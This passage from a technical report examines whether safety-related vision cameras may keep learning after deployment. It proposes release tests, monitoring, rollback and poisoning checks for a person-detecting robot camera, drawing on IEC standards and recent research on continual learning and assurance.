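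Stefanidou and colleagues also note that guidelines from different standards bodies differ in scope and sometimes contradict each other. The two definitions of concept drift show that this can happen even within ISO/IEC. Evaluation methods also vary, which makes reported results inconsistent. CEN's draft on evaluation could reduce this inconsistency by specifying how to calculate each measure, but it would not settle how often to test a model that keeps changing.

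The team warns that too many standards could hold back innovation, and suggests borrowing safety principles from fields such as aviation and healthcare. Those two fields currently differ on learning after deployment. European aviation guidance calls for frozen models, while FDA guidance allows for adaptive ones.

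## What a specification for self-learning vision systems would have to require

Anyone drafting a camera specification first has to decide whether a safety-related camera may keep learning after deployment, because locked and learning models need different tests.

### The case for a locked model

An assessor who tests a locked camera tests the same model that will run in the factory. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that testing the same model matters more for neural networks than for ordinary software. Nobody can work out from a network's weights how it will behave, so the only good evidence comes from testing it on a random sample of cases from its intended use, drawn after training. Any change to the weights calls for a new sample. They add that frequent automated updates arrive too fast for tests as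 rigorous as the original one, and that no test can establish in advance how a self-adapting model will develop. However, they accept a small number of controlled updates between full assessments.

It is less clear when an updated system is still the same system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage program that its provider retrains overnight for about a month during a disease outbreak. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements it must meet and the level at which it meets them. By that test, a camera whose weights change every week could still count as the one the assessor approved.

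The weak point is the "level", which Ferrario describes as one figure that combines many requirements. This figure could stay the same while the camera missed more people, as overall accuracy could in the earlier example of missed cracks.

### The case for learning in service

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues against treating a fixed model as the safe choice. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward, a number that indicates how well each action turned out. Developers usually train such a program, freeze it and retrain it once its performance has dropped too far. The paper argues that this only postpones the problem, because the surroundings change, the program's own actions change them further, the goals shift, and situations arise that training did not include. A fixed program then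 either degrades or needs people to step in, and Behdin and colleagues consider both unsafe.

Two of their examples are commercial. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, learns from the suggestions that users accept and replaces its model every one and a half to two hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions after the change, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The taxi service Lyft began matching drivers to passengers with a program that learns in service in 2021, which brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. (Nessler and colleagues wrote two years later that nobody seriously considered releasing self-optimising AI.)

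The team acknowledges that the argument applies only where a trustworthy reward is still available after deployment. Without a reward, the program has nothing to learn from, and even when there is one, a failing sensor can corrupt it.

### Which argument holds for cameras

Behdin and colleagues are right that locked models degrade, as the tests on rotated digits and foggy images showed for vision. Their remedy is harder to apply to vision systems because it requires a reward, and most cameras receive none. A weld camera comes close to having one if every part later goes through a pressure test. Methods such as Tent have no reward and learn from the model's own confidence instead. In long runs, they often did worse than the locked model they started from.

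The feedback a safety camera does receive is also one-sided. Suppose a camera stops a robot whenever a person comes near, and makes 20 needless stops a day. The operator restarts the robot each time, which gives the software about 5,000 corrections in a working year, all in favour of stopping less often. If the camera misses someone and the person walks out unharmed, nobody notices and the software receives no correction. Software that learned only from restarts would gradually come to ignore people.

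The commercial systems can also make errors that would be unacceptable in a safety camera. A bad code suggestion wastes a second of the programmer's time. Even Cursor Tab learns between releases rather than after every request, which would leave time for a test.

A ban on all learning would therefore be too broad, since some cameras do get reliable labels. But the evidence gives little support for letting a safety camera change the model it is using. At most, it supports updating a separate copy that takes over only after passing a test. The specification below follows that rule.

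### An example: a camera that stops a robot

The camera in this invented example hangs above a robot and records 25 frames a second. If a neural network detects a person in a marked danger zone, the camera cuts the robot's power. The maker promises a response within 0.2 seconds.

The closest existing documents cover simpler devices. IEC's *Safety of machinery*, Part 4-2 (2022), is a technical specification for cameras that monitor a fixed pattern, such as a checkerboard on the floor, and react when something blocks the view of it. IEC's *Safety of machinery*, Part 4-3 (2022), covers stereo cameras, which measure distance from two viewpoints. Neither document covers complex classification of the detected object, which is what a person-detecting network does. The working group behind both documents recommended independent expert review even for these simpler cameras, and considered the cameras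 unsuitable for safety use if such a review could not establish a high level of confidence.

Several requirements in Part 4-2 still make sense for a network. In the tables below, "IEC" marks a requirement found in Part 4-2, although extending it to a learning camera is an inference. "Proposed" marks a requirement inferred from the research on drift, forgetting and attacks. The proposed figures are illustrations, and a manufacturer would have to derive its own from a risk assessment.

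### What may change, and which images may be used

| Subject | Requirement | Measurement | Pass condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working model | Model, danger zone and alarm threshold stay fixed until an authorised person installs an approved version with a key or password | Compare a digital fingerprint of the files with the approved one at every start | Identical | IEC for the key or password, the rest proposed |
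| Learning copy | Only the last layer may change, and the copy can't control the robot | Compare all other layers with the original, and try to trigger a stop from the copy | No difference and no stop | Proposed |
| Training images | Labels come from a person or an independent sensor, never from the camera's own predictions | A second person labels 300 random training images | Every label has a recorded source, and no image of a person has the label "empty" | Proposed |

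IEC's Part 4-2 prohibits any adjustment of the detection zone or detection capability without a security measure such as a key, a password or a tool, which on its own seems to rule out automatic learning. But the same document lists "automatic adaption of algorithm/routines" among the influences that must not reduce detection below the stated limits, which implies that some automatic adaptation is acceptable. The two provisions are consistent if software may adapt as long as detection never falls below what the maker specified.

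The document also contains a useful precedent for keeping learning and use apart. Some cameras can set their own detection zone, but the setting becomes valid only after a person has physically checked it by entering every segment of the zone along its border, within a strip at most 0.75 metres wide.

A maker might instead offer a computed region of weights in which every model is safe, as in the method by Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling. The buyer should then ask how large the region is. As they note, a region that contains only the original weights meets the definition but allows no updates.

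Nessler and colleagues would object to the rule on training images. They regard restrictions on training data as futile at best, because only a test of the finished model shows how it behaves. That is a good argument against rules that promise fairness through "representative" training data. It is weaker here, because they also accept that random tests don't measure resistance to deliberate attacks. If someone has taught the camera to ignore a particular jacket, 3,000 random test images may not include that jacket. A record of where each label came from at least lets an investigator check the sources of the labels for signs of an attack.

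### The release test

| Subject | Requirement | Measurement | Pass condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The camera detects people standing still or moving at up to 1.6 metres a second | Staged entries from every side of the zone | Robot receives the stop signal within 0.2 seconds | IEC for the speed |
| Clothing | Detection works for black, white and reflective surfaces and for clothes that match the floor | Staged entries in each kind of clothing | No misses in 3,000 entries across all clothing and postures | IEC for surfaces, proposed for the number |
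| Posture | Detection works for people who are standing, kneeling, crouching, lying down, carrying a large box or partly hidden | Staged entries in each posture | As above | Proposed |
| Forgetting | The candidate detects everyone that the approved model detected | Replay of recorded entries from the site | No new misses | Proposed |
| Motionless person | Detection continues however long a person stays still | Test figure left in the zone for 96 hours, with at least one update during that time | Robot remains stopped throughout | IEC for the 96 hours, proposed for the update |

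The release test should measure response time because an update can make a camera respond more slowly without making it less accurate. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 32 centimetres in 0.2 seconds. If the new model needs three more frames to detect the person, they get another 19 centimetres closer to the robot. The factory may not have allowed for that extra distance when it set the edge of the danger zone.

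IEC specifies the surfaces and shapes of its test objects. The black surface reflects less than 5% of the light, the white one reflects 80% to 90%, and a third is made of the reflective material used in safety vests. Cylinders represent fingers and hands, cones represent arms and legs, and a sphere up to 20 centimetres across represents the thickness of a body. These objects suit a camera that reacts to anything that blocks a pattern. But a network trained to recognise people might rightly ignore a black cylinder, and detecting a sphere would not show that it can recognise a kneeling worker. Testing such a network therefore requires real people, or realistic figures where a person would be at risk.

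Testing every combination of these conditions makes the test too large. Six postures, five kinds of clothing and three levels of light give 90 combinations. If the maker spreads 3,000 entries evenly across them, each combination gets about 33. By the rule of three, a test with no misses then supports a miss rate of at most 0.1% for that mix. For any single combination, such as a crouching person in grey overalls in dim light, it rules out only miss rates above about 9%. Supporting 0.1% for every combination would take 270,000 entries. The maker therefore has to concentrate on the combinations that look most dangerous, and an assessor has to judge whether the maker chose well.

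The 96-hour test suits learning systems very well, though it was not designed for them. The surveillance camera described earlier blended each frame into its picture of the empty scene and stopped detecting an abandoned bag after 55 seconds. A safety camera that worked this way would eventually stop detecting a worker lying unconscious on the floor. To keep detecting the bag for 96 hours, the surveillance camera would have to blend in new frames about 6,000 times more slowly, and it would then need four days to absorb even half of a change in the lighting. A camera that learns overnight would go through four updates during the test, but one that learns monthly might go through none, so the test has to include at least one update.

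### Monitoring, fallback and rollback

| Subject | Requirement | Measurement | Pass condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical faults | The camera notices dirt, ageing parts and a dimming lamp if they weaken detection | Dirty the lens and dim the lamp | Robot stops within 5 seconds | IEC |
| Missed people | A light barrier at the entrance registers everyone who crosses it, and software compares this with the camera's detections | Staged entries with the camera's detections suppressed | Every disagreement stops the robot and raises an alarm | Proposed |
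| Fallback | After an alarm, the robot stays stopped until an authorised person releases it | Trigger each alarm and try to restart without authorisation | Robot doesn't restart | IEC for lock-out after component drift, the rest proposed |
| Rollback | Staff can restore the last approved model with all its settings | Unannounced drill every three months | Complete within 10 minutes, followed by a short walking test | Proposed |

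IEC requires a camera to detect, within five seconds, any drift or ageing of its components that would reduce detection below the stated value, and then to lock the machine out. No known method could detect a drop in the network's accuracy that quickly, because five seconds of video contain 125 nearly identical frames, often of an empty floor. The specification therefore needs a time limit for physical faults and a separate method for finding people the network has missed.

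The light barrier supplies labels that don't depend on the camera, which brings the camera closer to meeting the condition set by Behdin and colleagues. It can't replace the camera, because it registers only that someone crossed a line, not whether the person is still inside. It also misses anyone who climbs over the fence. If 40 people enter a day, the factory needs 75 days to collect 3,000 comparisons, so monitoring confirms the promised miss rate very slowly, although each disagreement triggers an immediate stop.

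A factory might also push a test figure into the zone at the start of each shift. Images of that figure have to stay out of the training data, or the network could learn to recognise the figure while getting worse at recognising people.

Rollback time matters less for safety here than for an inspection camera, because the robot stands still until someone has restored the old model. The danger comes before the alarm. If a bad update makes the camera miss 5% of the 40 people who enter each day, it misses two a day on average. A slow rollback creates a different risk, because a supervisor whose production line has stopped may be tempted to bypass the camera. The drill tests whether staff can restore the model quickly enough to avoid that temptation.

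### Records, attacks and the off switch

| Subject | Requirement | Measurement | Pass condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The maker can trace every decision to a model version, and every version to its images, tests and approver | An assessor picks ten past decisions and asks the maker to repeat them | All ten give the same result | Machinery Regulation for keeping decision data, the rest proposed |
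| Tampering | Covering the lens or moving the floor pattern can't silently disable detection | Try each kind of interference | Output signal within 5 seconds | IEC |
| Poisoning | Objects placed in view can't teach the camera to ignore people | Leave a distinctive jacket on a stand during a learning period, then test people wearing it | No new misses | Proposed |
| Switching learning off | Any worker may pause learning, but only a named person with a key may resume it | Pause learning for a day and compare the copy's weights | No change, and person detection keeps working | Proposed |

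The jacket test covers a kind of poisoning that checking the labels can't find. Suppose someone leaves an orange jacket on a stand inside the danger zone for a week, and staff correctly label the images "no person". From hundreds of these images, the network may learn that an orange jacket doesn't mean a person, and start to ignore a worker who wears it. This can happen by accident. The release test should therefore include people wearing whatever clothing appeared often in the latest training images.

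The off switch needs one function to pause learning and another to stop the robot and restore the earlier model. Pausing prevents further changes but leaves in place whatever the working model has already learned, so it isn't enough when a worker suspects that the camera has got worse. The requirement for a key also addresses a weakness in the Navy prototype by Goodman and colleagues, in which a software setting could turn off human approval. Nobody should be able to turn off approval in the robot camera.

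### Finding numbers that hold at every site

Some of IEC's figures, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, can apply everywhere because they describe people or physical faults. A permitted miss rate can't, because its effect depends on how often people enter the robot's zone. A miss rate of 0.1% leads to about ten misses in a working year if people enter 40 times a day, but only about one miss in ten years if they enter twice a week.

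The surroundings also differ between sites. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) studied a camera that triggers emergency braking on a driverless factory vehicle. They point out that the safety argument for one shop floor may not hold on another where the corridors are narrower or the vehicle drives faster.

A specification can instead prescribe how to set the minimum performance. Nessler and colleagues want this minimum to come from a risk analysis of the particular use. They also want that use described so precisely that independent engineers would collect the same kind of test cases. For the robot camera, "people in a factory" is too vague. A usable description would give the range of lighting, the clothing worn on each shift, the camera's height and the tasks people carry out inside the zone.

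This makes results from different sites harder to compare, and buyers can no longer look for a single pass mark. A more general obstacle, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), is that mature, shared methods for testing AI are still emerging. A committee that fixed a detailed method now might have to replace it within a few years.

### Testing the process and reaching later versions

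A complete deployment is only one trial of an update rule, so an assessor can hardly run enough of them to show that the rule is safe. It is much easier to test the maker's release procedure, which decides whether a learned update goes into use. The assessor could prepare 60 faulty candidate models, some that ignore crouching people and some that react too slowly, and submit them to the procedure. If it rejects all 60, it probably lets through at most 5% of faults of those kinds. This doesn't show that the camera learns anything useful, but a camera that learns nothing is no more dangerous than one whose model is locked. The test covers only the faults that assessors think to plant.

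*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, warns that successful adaptation doesn't show that a model is still safe after the update. It found little direct evidence so far for automatic recertification of continuously updated world models.

Assessors also need to see the versions that come after the one they approved. If 1,000 cameras learn separately and update once a week, they produce 52,000 versions a year. An assessor could draw 60 at random and repeat the release test on them, using recorded images. If all 60 pass, probably no more than 5% of that year's versions would fail. The maker would only need to run the chosen versions on images the assessor supplies, without handing over the weights.

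Those images have to be new. Nessler and colleagues call fixed certification test sets a fallacy, because there is always a risk that knowledge of a commercially important test will influence training. The contract therefore has to give the assessor access to the site, or to new recordings from it, for as long as the cameras keep learning. If a factory refuses in order to protect trade secrets or its workers' privacy, the certificate should cover only the versions the assessor has tested.

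### Safety arguments that change with the system

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists several approaches that researchers have proposed for keeping a certificate up to date, including dynamic assurance cases, runtime certification and through-life assurance. Most build on safety cases like those under UL 4600, in which operating data can show that a claim is false. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that operating data should be able to strengthen, weaken or overturn a claim, and notes that the rules for this have yet to be worked out.

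In a prototype for their factory vehicle, Cheng and colleagues turned pieces of evidence into formulas or measurable values and gave them searchable tags. One claim was that needless braking is a nuisance but not a danger, because any vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance. If the factory speeds up the vehicles behind, a search for "braking distance" finds this claim and the software can check whether it still holds. If all the evidence still holds after a change, the engineers only update the stored values. If some of it fails, they collect more data or improve the model, and if the argument no longer fits the system, people have to rewrite it.

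This works well for a new corridor or a faster vehicle, which affects a few claims. New weights are harder to handle because they put every test result for the old weights in doubt. After each update, the search would highlight nearly all the evidence about detection, and the maker would have to repeat the release test.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach a changing degree of confidence to each claim. Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During operation, software looks at ten frames at a time and counts a frame as a failure if the network misses at least half of the cones in it. From r successes and s failures, it calculates

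belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Nine good frames and one bad one give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The software merges these values with the existing confidence in the claim, then applies an extra penalty for the failure. Confidence therefore drops immediately after a failure and recovers slowly, which is sensible for a safety device.

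The method would have two serious problems if it were applied to the robot camera. First, it requires the true number of objects, which the team knew only because it ran the test in a simulator. Second, its published rule counts a frame with no cones as a success. A danger zone is empty most of the time, so confidence in the camera would rise all night as it correctly found nobody, even if it could no longer detect people. The maker would have to count each time a person enters the zone instead of counting frames. The method also assumes that each group of ten frames is independent, although ten frames last less than half a second at 25 frames a second.

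Other proposals link monitoring to the certificate. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems in which a warning during operation triggers a new safety evaluation. For the robot camera, such a rule would also have to specify whether the robot may keep running during the evaluation. The evaluation protects nobody until it ends if the robot keeps running, but requiring the robot to stop gives the maker a strong incentive to set the warning threshold too high.

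### Cost and box-ticking

Assessment catalogues take a simpler approach and list everything that a maker has to document and test. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* applies its full training and testing requirements to every retraining. But a maker can complete such a list without showing that the product works. Nessler and colleagues criticised the 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act for this, saying that it required a huge volume of documents but no testable level of quality. They warned that such an assessment creates false trust. One of them, Doms, works for TÜV Austria, a certification company that would gain business from compulsory testing. The final Act still leaves it to standards to set the figures.

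The specification for the robot camera has this weakness too. A maker could stage 3,000 entries with the same two employees in the same overalls and truthfully report no misses. The pass conditions help only if someone independent of the maker chooses the people, the clothing and the timing.

Independent testing takes a lot of staff time. At one minute each, 3,000 staged entries into the danger zone take 50 hours, not counting the time needed to prepare the clothing and check the recordings. If a new model were released every week, staging the entries would require more than one full-time person. With four releases a year, it would take 200 hours a year. Recorded entries take less time, but they become less useful as a test with repeated use and can't show how well the camera works in this month's lighting.

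Nessler and colleagues consider a large testing effort inevitable in many applications, though they allow some synthetic images and extra sampling of critical cases if the maker can justify them mathematically. The cost of testing may determine whether a small manufacturer uses self-learning at all. If each release needs 50 hours of staged entries, a person detector that can learn every night has little advantage, and releasing a new locked model four times a year would give customers most of the benefit.
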